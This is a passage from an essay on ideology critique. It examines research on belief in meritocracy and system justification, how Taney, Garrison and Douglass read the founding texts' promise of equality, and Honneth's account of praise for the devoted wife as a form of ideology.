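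Studies of schools have had mixed results. The psychologist Céline Darnon and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a text about either merit at school or whether frogs can anticipate disasters. Poorer children then did worse than richer ones in French and mathematics, and the gap was wider among those who had read about merit. Madeira and colleagues put the gap at 4.43 standard deviations in the merit group and 0.80 in the other, but a gap of 4.43 after one short text is so large that it is probably a miscalculation. In another of Darnon's experiments, reading about merit had no significant effect on adults' interest in a teaching method meant to equalise results.

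The effect may depend on how people understand merit. The psychologist Sheri Levy and colleagues had participants read a report that people who work hard succeed. Children of 10 to 12 and teenagers of 14 to 16 then became more favourable to equality (*d* = 0.52 and 0.43), whereas adults of 18 to 25 became less favourable (*d* = −0.34). Levy's team argues that the belief can serve as an "equalizer", a promise that anybody can get ahead, or as a justification for leaving people where they are. In a later experiment, participants who used the work ethic to justify inequality gave less money to a homeless shelter than those who thought about what it means (*d* = −0.62).

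Madeira and colleagues conclude that reminders of merit generally make people judge low-status groups more harshly, especially in workplaces. They acknowledge that some of the evidence is weak. Seventeen of the 33 experiments they reviewed did not check whether the reminder had worked, and the reviewers lacked the data to test whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. They did the review partly because experiments in their own laboratory had produced conflicting results.

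It is also unclear which belief the experiments changed. In *The merit of meritocracy*, Son Hing, Bobocel and colleagues (2011) treat merit as a principle of justice as well as a possible excuse for hierarchy. They call the belief that rewards *should* follow merit prescriptive and the belief that they *do* descriptive. Madeira and colleagues report that people who hold the descriptive belief also tend to score higher on measures of racism and authoritarianism, while the prescriptive belief seems to have no connection with hostility to low-status groups. Only the prescriptive belief is an ideal, and someone who holds it and thinks society falls far short of it has a reason to protest. Many of the experiments activated both beliefs at once, so they can't show that the ideal alone legitimates inequality.

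### Managers in a firm that professes merit

Castilla and Benard examined what happens when an employer announces that it rewards merit. They ran three experiments with 445 people who had managerial experience. The 229 participants in the first were mostly business students aged around 30, and four-fifths had worked as managers. Participants played managers at an invented company and divided a $1,000 bonus among three employees. Two, Michael and Patricia, had the same score of 4 out of 5 and similar written comments, which the researchers swapped between them at random. The third, Robert, had a lower score and was included to make the study's purpose less obvious.

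Before deciding, each participant read five "core company values" and ticked those they agreed with. In one version, bonuses depended entirely on performance and the company aimed to reward everyone fairly. In the other, managers awarded bonuses at their discretion and the company aimed to evaluate everyone regularly. A second experiment, with 115 participants, replaced Robert with a woman called Linda, in case participants had been comparing Michael with a weaker man.

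| Average bonus | Michael | Patricia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, discretion | $368.16 | $419.69 | $51.53 more for Patricia |
| First experiment, merit | $418.75 | $372.37 | $46.38 more for Michael |
| Second experiment, discretion | $363.60 | $410.50 | $46.90 more for Patricia |
| Second experiment, merit | $412.30 | $378.37 | $33.93 more for Michael |

Male and female participants behaved alike. Castilla and Benard suggest that people who feel sure of their own fairness watch themselves less closely and so act on stereotypes more freely, but they did not test this explanation. They did test an alternative, that participants took the talk of fairness as a hint that the company had been lenient towards women. If so, participants who read about merit should have been more likely to attribute Patricia's success to luck or help, and they were not.

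A sceptic might say that Patricia did better when managers had discretion because participants guessed the purpose of the study and tried too hard to be fair to her. According to Madeira and colleagues' figures, that advantage disappeared in the third experiment, but Michael still did better than her by 0.30 standard deviations where the company professed merit. In a separate experiment, Thomson compared a company that paid for merit with one that paid for seniority. The woman received less in both, and the gap was much larger under merit pay (*d* = −1.69 against −0.47). These results support Castilla and Benard, although every participant in their experiments knew that the employees were fictional and that no one would lose any money.

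Evidence from real companies is less clear. In 2008 Castilla found that women and ethnic minorities at a large service firm received smaller raises than white men with the same performance scores, jobs and supervisors. The firm had already introduced merit pay, so nobody could tell whether the policy caused the gap or the gap existed despite it. Women in Academia Report's *Do Merit-Based Pay Systems Reduce the Gender Compensation Gap?* describes a later study that followed almost 400,000 employees at nearly 400 firms for twelve years. The gender gap in bonuses was larger at firms with merit pay than at firms that paid by seniority, but the gap in total annual earnings was not significantly larger. If managers favour men when they award bonuses, the effect on women's total earnings may be modest.

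These studies of people who hand out rewards suggest that professing a commitment to merit can lead them to violate it, much as Jaeggi's account of self-defeating norms would predict. A firm could respond by publishing its bonuses and making managers explain them. Whether an employee with a smaller bonus thinks she deserved it is a separate question.

### Do people at the bottom defend the system?

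The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory in 1994 to explain why members of disadvantaged groups sometimes accept negative stereotypes of themselves. *A quarter century of system justification theory* (Jost, 2019) describes how researchers later extended the theory to judgements of fairness, legitimacy and deservingness. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves and of their group, and they have a separate need to see existing social arrangements as fair. These three motives are compatible for a rich man, but a poor man who regards the system as fair has to accept that his own group's position is fair too.

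In 2003, Jost and three colleagues predicted from this conflict that the poor might even defend the system more strongly than the rich, if they felt the conflict more sharply. People feel uncomfortable when their attitudes clash, and they may ease the discomfort by changing one of them. A poor man can't easily change his position in society, so he may persuade himself that the system is just.

Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the prediction that low-status people see the system as more legitimate than high-status people do. The study used data on 151,794 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. On average, low-status people saw the system as less legitimate, or there was almost no difference. The predicted effect should be stronger where inequality is high, because the conflict is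 worse there, but Brandt found little sign of this. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, classes Brandt's study as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

Later surveys agree with Brandt's. Vargas-Salfate, Paez and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Social Dominance Theory and System Justification*, questioned 14,936 people in 19 countries and found that high-status people justified the system more. In 2020 Brandt and a large international team published *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy Across Countries*, a study of 12,788 people in 30 countries with the same general result. The team also looked at eight conditions that might lead people who placed themselves lower to see the system as more legitimate. Some weakened the link between status and perceived legitimacy, but the team found none that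 reversed it.

The prediction is more accurate on narrower questions. In New Zealand, for instance, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than respondents of European descent did. But they were no more supportive of the political system as a whole, and Māori supported it least.

The social psychologists Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears doubt that explaining cases like these requires a separate motive. They argue that people may support an unequal system for the sake of a group they belong to. For example, a poor American may defend American institutions out of attachment to the country, or members of a low-ranking group may back the existing rules because they hope to rise under them. In *Reactions to group devaluation and social inequality* (2016), Owuamalam, Rubin and Issmer compared such explanations with Jost's and found support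 for their own in Malaysia.

The two theories differ about disadvantaged people who identify strongly with their own group. On Jost's theory, this loyalty should compete with the wish to see the system as fair, so strong identifiers should defend the system less than weak identifiers do. On the rival theory, they should often defend it more, provided the hierarchy looks stable and legitimate and the group has not organised to oppose it.

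Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, combined 84 papers with 395,855 participants. The average correlation between identification and system justification was weak for high-status groups (0.19) and practically zero for low-status groups (0.01). Neither theory predicted a zero. When the researchers looked only at hierarchies that were stable or legitimate, they found a positive correlation among low-status groups, as the rival theory predicts. That supports their side of the dispute (Rubin and Spears are also co-authors). But part of the result is almost a truism, because people who regard a hierarchy as legitimate can be expected to call the system fair.

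Jost and his colleagues have since accepted that disadvantaged people who identify with their nation tend to defend its system. They can also point out that the 2003 prediction applied only to people with a weak attachment to their own group. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the theory, which no longer implies that poor people are usually the strongest believers in the system that keeps them poor.

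The surveys do not show that poor people reject the system, either. If a cleaner rates the fairness of her society at 4 out of 7 and a banker rates it at 5, the banker supports the system more strongly, but the cleaner's rating might still be higher than the facts justify. Comparing classes can't show how much of either rating comes from belief in merit.

### Obedience without belief

Many Marxists gave belief a much larger role. They turned Marx's claim about ruling ideas into what became known as the dominant ideology thesis, the view that people obey because schools and newspapers have taught them to accept those ideas. The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner attacked the thesis in 1980, arguing that dominant ideas mainly united the dominant class and that most other people obeyed because they had to earn a living.

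The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to doubt that such teaching works well on the people at the bottom. They tend to spend less time in school, see less of the elite press and trust experts less. They can also check what they hear against their own lives. They need no special education to reject a hierarchy mentally, because anyone can imagine it reversed, as in the biblical promise that the last shall be first. The political scientist James Scott found many examples of subordinate groups imagining such reversals.

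Some writers have treated the lack of revolt as proof that oppressed people believe they are inferior. This is circular if the belief is supposed to explain why they do not revolt. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls the idea that oppressed people commonly fail to grasp their own interests the "Not-Very-Bright Thesis". She means the label as a harsh criticism, and it is fair when a theorist assumes, without asking them, that millions of people have misjudged their own lives. But it does not fit every claim that people are mistaken. A porter may overestimate how often porters' children become doctors because he has never seen the figures, and a banker may make the same mistake.

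The main alternative explanation is that people comply because resistance requires sacrifice and is hard to organise. The philosophers Joseph Heath, Lorna Finlayson and Kirun Sankaran all stress this point. Finlayson finds it unsurprising that most people do not rise up, since they are often frightened, confused or badly informed, and they care about other things besides politics.

A made-up strike shows how this can happen without any deception. Suppose that a hundred warehouse workers all think their pay is unfair, and that a strike will succeed if sixty of them join. If it succeeds, each striker gains $2,000. If it fails, the firm dismisses the strikers and each loses $6,000. A worker who thinks that the strike has a probability *p* of succeeding can expect to gain

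2,000*p* − 6,000(1 − *p*).

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. A worker who sees a 70% chance of success will stay at work, and if her colleagues reason the same way, there will be no strike even though they all want one. If the firm would give everyone the raise, including those who stayed at work, a worker who cared only about money would do better still by letting the others take the risk. A manager who saw them all clock in each morning could not tell from their attendance what they thought of their pay.

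Unlike the deception thesis, this explanation can account for protest that spreads quickly once resistance becomes less risky, even though nobody has changed their mind about what is fair. It also suggests different remedies. A pamphlet showing that the pay system is unjust would be wasted on the warehouse workers, who already think so, but a strike fund or a secret pledge to walk out once sixty people have signed might be enough.

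The difficulty of organising protest is a weaker explanation for why people accept inequality when they can dissent easily. Voting by secret ballot takes little effort and carries no risk of dismissal, yet many poor voters choose parties that promise less redistribution. They may have good reasons, such as distrust of the government or greater concern about crime. Some may also think that the rich have earned their money, and the difficulty of organising a strike would not explain that belief.

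The two explanations can also work together. In the warehouse, *p* depends on what each worker expects the others to do. A worker who assumes that most of the others believe in merit and blame themselves for their low pay will expect few to join. The ideal could then keep everyone at work even if nobody believed in it, as long as each worker thought the others did. Preference falsification, which Kuran studied, makes this mistake more likely.

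The survey results suggest that belief in merit has its greatest effect among high-status people. They are more likely to regard the system as fair, and they also set pay, choose whom to promote and write the rules. In *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance*, Zimmerman and Reyna (2013) found that Americans of every status endorsed their country's ideals more as a goal than as a description. But high-status people were slightly more likely to use those ideals to defend the existing system, and low-status people were more aware of the gap between the ideals and actual results.

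### Why contentment proves little

Even if belief in merit makes people more accepting of inequality, that doesn't show that the ideal is distorted. People who lose in court are more willing to accept the verdict when the court is fair, and that is no reason to think fairness is a trick. Son Hing and colleagues cite research in which employees were more satisfied and more helpful at work when they thought that rewards matched contributions. Some of those employees may have been right that rewards matched contributions where they worked.

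Belief in merit can also help people who have little. McCoy, Wellman and colleagues (2013), in *Is the belief in meritocracy palliative for members of low status groups?*, report evidence that it benefits their self-esteem and physical health by giving them a sense of control over their lives. Other studies in Madeira and colleagues' review link this belief to self-blame, depression and higher blood pressure, especially among people who face discrimination. A sense of control probably helps people who do have some control but harms those who blame themselves for what others have done to them.

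The ideal also deserves credit for what it replaced. Until 1871 a wealthy family could buy a son an officer's commission in most of the British army. Competitive examinations gave poorer candidates a chance they had not had, and soldiers had an interest in being led by someone competent. The ideal gives people who are passed over a specific ground for complaint. A woman who scored higher than the man who got the job can point to the scores, while a servant's daughter in a hereditary aristocracy would have had to attack the whole basis of rank. Castilla and Benard's results disturb only readers who think Patricia should have received as much as Michael for the same work, which is itself a judgement about merit.

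Critics of merit can accept all this and still object to the size of the rewards. Operating better than the other applicants is a good reason for a surgeon to get the post, but it does not settle whether she should earn three times as much as a nurse or thirty times as much. Her skill also owes something to luck, since she didn't choose her talents or her teachers. A defender can reply that high pay attracts able people into long training and demanding work. That may well be right in many cases, but the argument appeals to the benefits for patients, so it would justify only as much extra pay as is needed to produce them.

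A society could therefore keep competition for jobs open and narrow the pay gaps between them. This would also address part of the second critic's complaint, because successful parents would have less to pass on.

### The second test

If an ideal rightly contents people, their acceptance of an arrangement should depend on the facts about it. A second test is therefore whether belief in the ideal raises acceptance whatever those facts are, which would suggest that the ideal lulls people.

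To apply the test, a researcher needs at least two arrangements, one that follows the ideal and one that violates it, and participants who know which is which. For example, people might rate the fairness of two firms from 1 to 7. One firm promotes staff by an honest examination, and the other gives the directors' relatives the answers in advance. The ratings in this table are invented.

| | Honest firm | Rigged firm |
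|---|---|---|
| People who do not believe in merit | 5 | 3 |
| Believers who use merit as a standard | 6 | 2 |
| Believers for whom merit works as a cover | 6 | 5 |

Both kinds of believer accept the honest firm more readily than other people do, so a study must also include the rigged firm to tell them apart. Participants must be told about the rigging, because someone who approves of the firm without knowing this may still hold a sound ideal.

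The evidence on merit is mixed. In *Movin' on Up?*, Day and Fiske (2017) told some participants that few people move up or down the economic ladder, and told others that mobility was moderate. Those who heard that mobility was low defended the system less, partly because they were less convinced that their society rewards merit. This is consistent with people using merit as a standard for judging their society.

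Heiserman and Simpson (2017), in *Higher inequality increases the gap in the perceived merit of the rich and poor*, showed participants an unnamed society with either high or low inequality. Participants who saw the more unequal society thought that its rich and poor differed more in merit. A wider income gap is weak evidence of a wider gap in merit, since inheritance or corruption could produce the same income gap. If people reason this way about their own country, a rise in top incomes will make the rich look more deserving, whatever caused the rise.

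McCoy and Major's second experiment comes closest to the full design, because they varied both the reminder of merit and the mention of sexism. The women who had worked on the merit sentences saw less prejudice precisely where the experimenters had attributed the treatment to sexism, which is the pattern in the last row of the table. But each group had about ten women, so the experiment needs repeating with far larger numbers before anyone uses it to argue against merit.

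For now, the test counts more against the belief that a society already rewards merit than against the ideal of rewarding merit. A critic who wants to weaken that belief can publish figures on mobility, pay and promotion, and Day and Fiske's results give some reason to expect that people will respond to such figures.

Some ideals, such as the vassal's loyalty, can also fail the test even though they never contradict themselves in practice. His loyalty fails if he still thinks his lord's rule acceptable after the lord has stopped protecting him and seized his land. It passes if he withdraws his support at that point, although he may still never have asked why he needs a lord.

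## "All men are created equal" in a slaveholding republic

In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence proclaimed that all men are created equal and have rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Nearly a fifth of the people in the new country were slaves. Believers in merit mostly argue about whether their society rewards it, but Americans before the Civil War also argued about whom their ideal of equality covered. Slaveholders and abolitionists both claimed that ideal.

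### Three readings of the founding texts

Dred Scott, an enslaved man, had lived for years in territory where slavery was illegal. According to the National Archives' *Dred Scott*, he and his wife Harriet sued for their freedom on that ground. The Supreme Court ruled against them in March 1857. Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion, which CPTL's *The Dred Scott Case* (2021) reprints in part, held that no descendant of African slaves, even if free, could be an American citizen.

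Taney admitted that the Declaration's words "would seem to embrace the whole human family", but he concluded that the men behind it had never meant to include Black people, and that everyone at the time had understood this. Many of these men kept slaves, and he considered them too honourable to assert a principle that they were breaking.

Taney's reasoning would protect any government from the charge of breaking its promises, because a judge could treat each breach as proof that the promise was narrower than it sounded. If a city promised schooling to all children but built no school in its poorest district, a judge could conclude that the promise never included the children who live there.

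Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent that free Black men could vote in five of the original states when Americans adopted the Constitution, so some of them had doubtless voted on it. He also thought the founders had meant equality for everyone and had intended to bring it about as far as circumstances allowed. Abraham Lincoln gave a similar answer that June. He argued that the signers knew many people did not yet enjoy equal rights, and that they declared the right so that others could enforce it later. Lincoln read the Declaration as setting a goal, whereas Taney assumed it had to match what its signers were already doing.

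The abolitionist editor William Lloyd Garrison accepted the Declaration but rejected the Constitution. In his 1854 lecture *No Compromise with Slavery*, he explained that he was an abolitionist because he believed the Declaration. He demanded that Americans either free the slaves or stop talking about the rights of man. On 4 July that year he burned a copy of the Constitution in front of a crowd near Boston.

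Abolitionists once printed the Constitution in their pamphlets, certain that anyone who read it would oppose slavery. As the Massachusetts Historical Society's *A Covenant with Death and an Agreement with Hell* explains, many changed their minds in the early 1840s, after James Madison's notes of the Constitutional Convention were published and showed how the delegates had bargained over slavery. Garrison now wanted to dissolve the Union, and his followers refused to vote or hold office. The introduction to Douglass's *The Constitution of the United States* (2021) reports that Garrison felt vindicated by Taney's ruling.

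Garrison's ultimatum also let slaveholders become consistent by scaling back the ideals they professed. John Van Evrie, a pro-slavery writer, did this in his introduction to a pamphlet edition of the Dred Scott ruling. In the text reproduced in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (2018), he restates the doctrine of 1776 as one about "all (white) men".

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, followed Garrison at first but later broke with him over the Constitution. In his 1852 speech *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, Douglass called the national celebrations a sham and "a thin veil to cover up crimes". He refused to argue that slaves were human, because the slaveholders' own laws conceded it. Virginia could put a Black man to death for seventy-two crimes and a white man for only two of them, and Southern states made it an offence to teach slaves to read, while no such laws applied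 to cattle. Yet in the same speech he called the Constitution "a glorious liberty document" and said he drew encouragement from the Declaration.

Douglass defended this reading in *The American Constitution and the Slave*, a speech he gave in Glasgow in 1860. He argued that because the delegates had met behind closed doors, the public that adopted the Constitution agreed only to its text, not to anyone's secret intentions. The words "slave" and "white" appear nowhere in it. The preamble begins "We the people", and Black Americans are people. One clause required states to hand over runaways who owed "service or labour", but a slave had signed no contract and so owed nothing. Douglass thought that when a law could have either an innocent or a wicked meaning, a judge should choose the innocent one.

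| | Does the Declaration include Black Americans? | Does the Constitution protect slavery? | What should Americans do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taney | No | Yes | Leave slavery alone |
| Garrison | Yes | Yes | Dissolve the Union |
| Douglass, from the 1850s | Yes | No | Vote slavery out |

Douglass's history was weak in places. His modern editors point out that the delegates clearly meant the clause on runaways to cover slaves. He also praised the framers for intending to end the slave trade, right after telling his listeners to ignore what the framers intended. But his main concern was how to use a text once it exists. If legislators use virtuous language for a wicked purpose, he said, "we will put it to a good purpose". He also objected that leaving the Union would not free a single slave, and compared it to helping pirates rob a ship and then trying to make amends by rowing away in the longboat.

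### Why a free country needed a theory of race

Taney claimed that white people had regarded Africans as an inferior order of beings for more than a century before the Declaration. In *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America* (1990), the historian Barbara Fields argues that slavery came before the doctrine of race, which arose because Americans who professed liberty had to explain why some people did not have it.

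In Virginia in the 1620s, most of the people growing tobacco for others were English servants. Masters bought and sold them, staked them in card games and sometimes killed them without being punished. Few planters bought Africans, because a slave for life cost twice as much as a servant bound for five years and would probably die within that time. More planters bought Africans after the 1660s, when people began to live longer and fewer servants came. In 1676 landless freedmen, joined by servants and slaves, burned the colony's capital, which gave planters another reason to stop relying on Englishmen who would one day be free and armed.

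Lawmakers did not yet describe this in terms of race. A Maryland law of 1664 condemned "freeborne English women" who married slaves, without calling them white. A Virginia law of 1680 punished any slave who raised a hand against a Christian, but the index to an 1823 collection of Virginia's laws lists this as an offence against "a white man".

Where everyone owes obedience to somebody higher up, slavery needs no special explanation. But after the Revolution, most white Americans took liberty for granted as a gift of nature. Slaves were now an exception, and people who wanted to keep them needed a claim about nature to justify the exception. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, offered one in the 1780s when he suggested, "as a suspicion only", that Black people were inferior in body and mind.

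Fields supports her account with comparisons. Some Russian nobles believed serfs had black bones, but Russia professed no natural equality, and its nobles never developed as thorough a theory of inferiority as Americans did. The big planters of the American South thought most people of any colour should obey their betters, and tended to appeal to God's will instead of biology. Fields argues that the racial doctrine mattered most in the free North, where slavery was becoming a small exception to the general rule of liberty.

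If Fields is right, the ideal of equality helped create the need for racial ideology, but only in combination with slavery. Abolishing slavery would have removed the contradiction just as giving up equality would have. Black Americans drew that conclusion from the start. Fields notes that they claimed liberty as a natural right from the revolutionary era on and mostly rejected the books that purported to prove them inferior.

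Saxton (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of the White Republic*, instead traces the theory of white superiority to justifications of the slave trade, slavery and the seizure of land, which began long before 1776. A Virginia law of 1691 supports an earlier date, since it banished any "English or other white" person who married a Black or Indian partner. Fields can fairly answer that scattered prejudice is not yet a systematic doctrine, but this distinction limits her claim. The profession of equality may explain why Americans wanted a theory of race, but the theory built on contempt for Africans that already existed.

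### A contract among white people

Many philosophers justify government by appealing to an agreement that free and equal people have made, or would make if asked. In *The Racial Contract*, Mills argues that the agreement that shaped the modern world was in practice among white people. In his view, racial oppression was the setting in which philosophers wrote their theories of rights, not a blemish on otherwise universal theories.

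Mills, in *Social Contracts of Exploitation*, describes this contract as political, moral and epistemological: it governs who rules, whose interests count and what people treat as knowledge. He also calls it an exploitation contract because it determines who gets what. Although nobody formally signed it, Mills insists that the contract is real, and historians can point to its terms in conquests, slave codes and statutes. In 1790, for example, Congress limited naturalisation to free white persons.

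Taney's opinion in Dred Scott closely fits Mills's description of a racial contract. Taney wrote that "by common consent" the civilised world had excluded Black people from government. Curtis's evidence that Black people voted in five states counts against this, because those voters could hardly have agreed to their own exclusion. White Americans in 1787 seem to have been less united than either Taney or Mills suggests, and some of the exclusion came later.

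Mills's second claim, made in a 2005 essay included in *Black Rights White Wrongs*, is that ideal theory in philosophy is itself ideological. Ideal theory asks which principles would govern a society whose members all complied with them. John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the twentieth century, began with this question. A philosopher who describes a society that never had slavery cannot tell the descendants of slaves what anyone owes them. If most philosophers work on such societies, racial injustice goes unexamined, even though no one has denied it. Mills thought this suited a profession made up largely of comfortable white men.

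Defenders of ideal theory reply that nobody can recognise an injustice without some idea of what justice would be. *Uncommon Features* makes a more technical defence, following the philosopher Leif Hancox-Li. It argues that theories, whether ideal or not, contain no claims about the actual world, so critics who accuse a theory of misdescribing the world make a category mistake. A physicist who calculates how a block slides down a frictionless slope is not claiming that any real slope is frictionless. An engineer who then designs brakes from that calculation has misapplied it.

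This answers the charge that ideal theory is false, but not the charge that it diverts attention from injustice. As Geuss noted, true beliefs can divert attention too. To establish the second charge, Mills's supporters would need evidence that working on ideal theory makes people neglect actual injustice. They could, for example, compare what ideal theorists and other philosophers write about and support. Rawls's principles might also draw attention to injustice when readers compare them with their own society.

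Marxists object that Mills did not go far enough. Ferguson (2008) finds a striking parallel between Mills and Rawls, since both hold a liberal democratic outlook. Mills would hardly have denied this, as he hoped for a liberalism without racism that would keep the ideal of equality but change whom it served.

### How rulers arm their subjects

There is a strong argument for doing as Mills hoped. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist whom Mussolini imprisoned, held that a ruling group cannot rely on force alone. To win consent, it has to take some account of other people's interests and make real concessions. Nobody would believe its claim to govern for everyone's benefit if no one outside the group ever benefited.

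In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Walzer based a defence of social criticism on Marx's claim that a rising class presents its ideas as universal. Walzer argued that when intellectuals justify a ruling class by presenting its aims as universal, they set standards that the rulers will not meet, and critics can then hold the rulers to those standards. For example, a merchant who demands equality with dukes gives his servant an argument for equality with merchants.

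James Scott doubted that subordinate people are often deceived, and added that they can use official beliefs without fully sharing them. Russian peasants refused taxes and labour dues in the name of the tsar, insisting that such a good ruler must have freed them and that officials were hiding the decree. This was a relatively safe way to disobey, since they could claim to be loyal subjects misled by rumour. But it did not always protect them. In 1861 Anton Petrov, a peasant from the village of Bezdna, announced that he had found complete freedom in the text of the new emancipation law. Soldiers shot dozens of his followers and later executed him.

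Petrov read the tsar's law much as Douglass read the Constitution. A professed ideal can give people a shared demand and some protection in making it, but whether they win depends on what else they have.

### What the appeal to equality won

The clearest success in using the ideal of equality against slavery came early, in Massachusetts. The state's 1780 constitution declared all men "born free and equal", and in 1781 an enslaved woman known as Bett sued her owner under it. A jury freed her, and she took the name Elizabeth Freeman. Within a few years the state's courts no longer recognised slavery. Six other northern states ended it, most of them gradually.

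The same appeal to equality freed few people in the South, where slaveholders were more numerous and had more to lose. Justice John McLean, who also dissented in the Dred Scott case, recalled that leading men in both regions had expected slavery to die out, until cotton and sugar made slave labour more valuable. The number of slaves grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860.

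A country could also act against slavery without professing equality. Garrison quoted an Austrian law and a decree by the ruler of Tunis, each of which freed any slave who entered the country, and told his audience that both countries were ahead of the American republic. The ideal was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emancipation.

Slavery in the United States ended in a war. Fields emphasises that slaves saw the war as a fight for emancipation before Lincoln did, and that their actions forced him to treat it as one. She concludes that the only check on oppression is effective resistance. But in her own account of Virginia, ideals play a part too. Masters did not dare to enslave English servants for life, partly because generations of lower-class people in England had fought to limit their superiors' power, and those limits had become custom and law. Africans had fought in other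 places, and their earlier victories did not protect them in Virginia. On this account, a professed right is useful because it preserves what people won in the past, so that their descendants do not have to win it again.

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, overturned Taney's ruling on citizenship and promised everyone the equal protection of the laws. Southern states still segregated and disenfranchised Black citizens for most of the next century, but those citizens could still invoke that promise. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a boycott of the city's segregated buses that cost the bus company much of its income. They won a year later, after federal courts held that the segregation violated the amendment. In 1963, Martin Luther King described the founding texts as a promissory note on which America had defaulted. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964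 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

King knew that the appeal had limits. Mills opens *Black Rights White Wrongs* with King's complaint that the white moderate, "more devoted to 'order' than to justice", might be a greater obstacle than the Ku Klux Klan. Such people already professed equality, so reminding them of it was not enough. Boycotts and marches made it harder for them to wait.

The appeal also did little to repair past losses. When Congress freed the slaves in Washington in 1862, it compensated their owners. Fields points out that colonial servants were entitled to "freedom dues", sometimes including land, at the end of their terms. By Lincoln's time Americans had forgotten this precedent and called it folly to give freed slaves an unearned gift. In 2022 the Federal Reserve put the median wealth of white households at about $285,000 and that of Black households at about $45,000.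 Slavery is not the only cause of that gap, but a promise to treat everyone alike from now on does not return what earlier generations lost.

### The third test

These disputes suggest a third test, which is to identify whom people leave out when they apply the ideal and ask whether those excluded can restate it in their own favour.

People excluded from the ideal of equality could use it to argue for their own inclusion. Frederick Douglass could claim it for Black Americans by taking its words at face value. In 1848 a women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, which Douglass attended, declared that "all men and women are created equal". Anyone who admired the original could recognise the new version as the same ideal, applied to more people. By contrast, a serf can only reject the ideal that noble blood entitles a man to command, because he cannot restate it to include himself.

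If a state forbids people to learn to read, as Southern states did with slaves, a critic applying the test cannot treat their silence as evidence that they have nothing to say. Powerful people can also restate an ideal. Fields notes that Southern secessionists rallied white farmers with the slogan "We will never be slaves", using the language of liberty to defend slavery. The critic must also ask whether the restated ideal would leave anyone less dominated.

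Even a successful restatement may bring people into an arrangement that is bad for them. After the Civil War, former slaves gained the freedom to sell their labour, but most had no land and had to work for those who did. Many fell into debts that kept them on the same farms for years. The ideal of free labour now included them, but they were in much the same position as Marx's spinner, usually with fewer employers to choose from.

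## Praise for the devoted wife

Black Americans could protest their exclusion from the ideal of equality, but a Victorian wife could not make that complaint about the ideal of the devoted wife, which its admirers had designed for her. The poet Coventry Patmore celebrated the devoted wife in *The Angel in the House*, which began to appear in 1854. Virginia Woolf later mocked her as a woman who sacrificed herself every day: "if there was a draught, she sat in it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* treats her as a hard case for philosophers because she seems to want the life she leads.

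Praise for wives often came from people who wanted to keep women out of public life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self*, philosophers who considered women emotional and unprincipled recommended confining them to the home, where those supposed vices could become the virtues of a sympathetic wife and mother.

### How praise secures compliance

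The German philosopher Axel Honneth discussed such cases in "Recognition as Ideology", an essay first published in German in 2004. Honneth, a member of the Frankfurt School, had built his social theory on recognition, which means affirming a person's valuable qualities and acting accordingly. He thought people need recognition from others to respect themselves and run their own lives. The French Marxist Louis Althusser, however, had held that schools, churches and other institutions address people as pupils, believers or workers until they see themselves that way and do what the role requires. If all recognition works like this, Honneth's theory is based on a tool of domination.

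Honneth admitted that some recognition works like this. A slave whose master keeps praising his loyalty may take pride in it and serve willingly. For centuries churches, parliaments and newspapers praised the good housewife, which encouraged women to accept the work men had assigned them. Public admiration for heroic soldiers brought in volunteers for war.

The praise was often true. A woman who had nursed four children through scarlet fever had shown skill and courage, and a preacher who said so was right. The self-respect she gained from the praise could be real too. Honneth suggests that a master's esteem might have given a slave some inner independence, and that public respect for mothers partly made up for women's exclusion from other work. Racist insults may keep people down, but they don't make anyone eager to serve. Honneth thinks praise can win willing service, but only if the people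 who receive it find it believable and feel that it sets them apart.

His modern example is the employee whose managers call him an entrepreneur of his own labour. They tell him that his job is a vocation and that each change of post is his own decision. He may well prefer this description to being called a wage labourer, but it also prepares him to accept short contracts, irregular hours and the blame if his career goes badly.

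Honneth distinguishes genuine recognition from distorted recognition by whether a society that recognises people in a new way also changes its laws, institutions or distribution of money so that they can live as the praise describes. Recognition is ideological if the society promises people a status but withholds the material and legal means to enjoy it, because providing them would upset the existing order. For example, a call centre might tell its staff to show initiative while scripting their words and timing their breaks with software, so they would have to fake the initiative.

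### What a wife could call her own

Admirers of the devoted wife said that she ruled the home and that her husband would provide for her. English law shows how far she could rely on these claims.

| | 1850 | 1950 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Her wages and savings belonged to her husband | She kept her wages, but savings from the housekeeping money belonged to him | She keeps her wages and owns half of any savings from housekeeping money |
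| Divorce | She needed a private Act of Parliament, which only four women ever obtained | She could divorce on the same grounds as he could, but usually had no share in a house he had bought | She need not prove fault, and courts count housework as a contribution when they divide property |
| Paid work | Universities and most professions did not admit her | Employers could refuse to hire her because she was married | Employers may not refuse her for being married |

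In 1850 the praise clearly failed Honneth's criterion. A husband could sell the furniture his wife had bought with her own wages, so she ruled the home only as long as he let her. Parliament gave wives control of their earnings in 1870 and of their other property in 1882, but a full-time housewife had no earnings to control. People praised housewives for thrift, but the law gave whatever they saved from the housekeeping money to their husbands. In 1943, for example, the Court of Appeal ruled that about £100 a Mrs Blackwell had saved this way belonged to her husband.

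Later reforms closed much of the gap. Since 1970 English courts dividing a couple's property have had to consider what each spouse did for the family, including looking after the home. The same sermon in praise of wives might therefore have been ideological in 1850 but be largely fair today.

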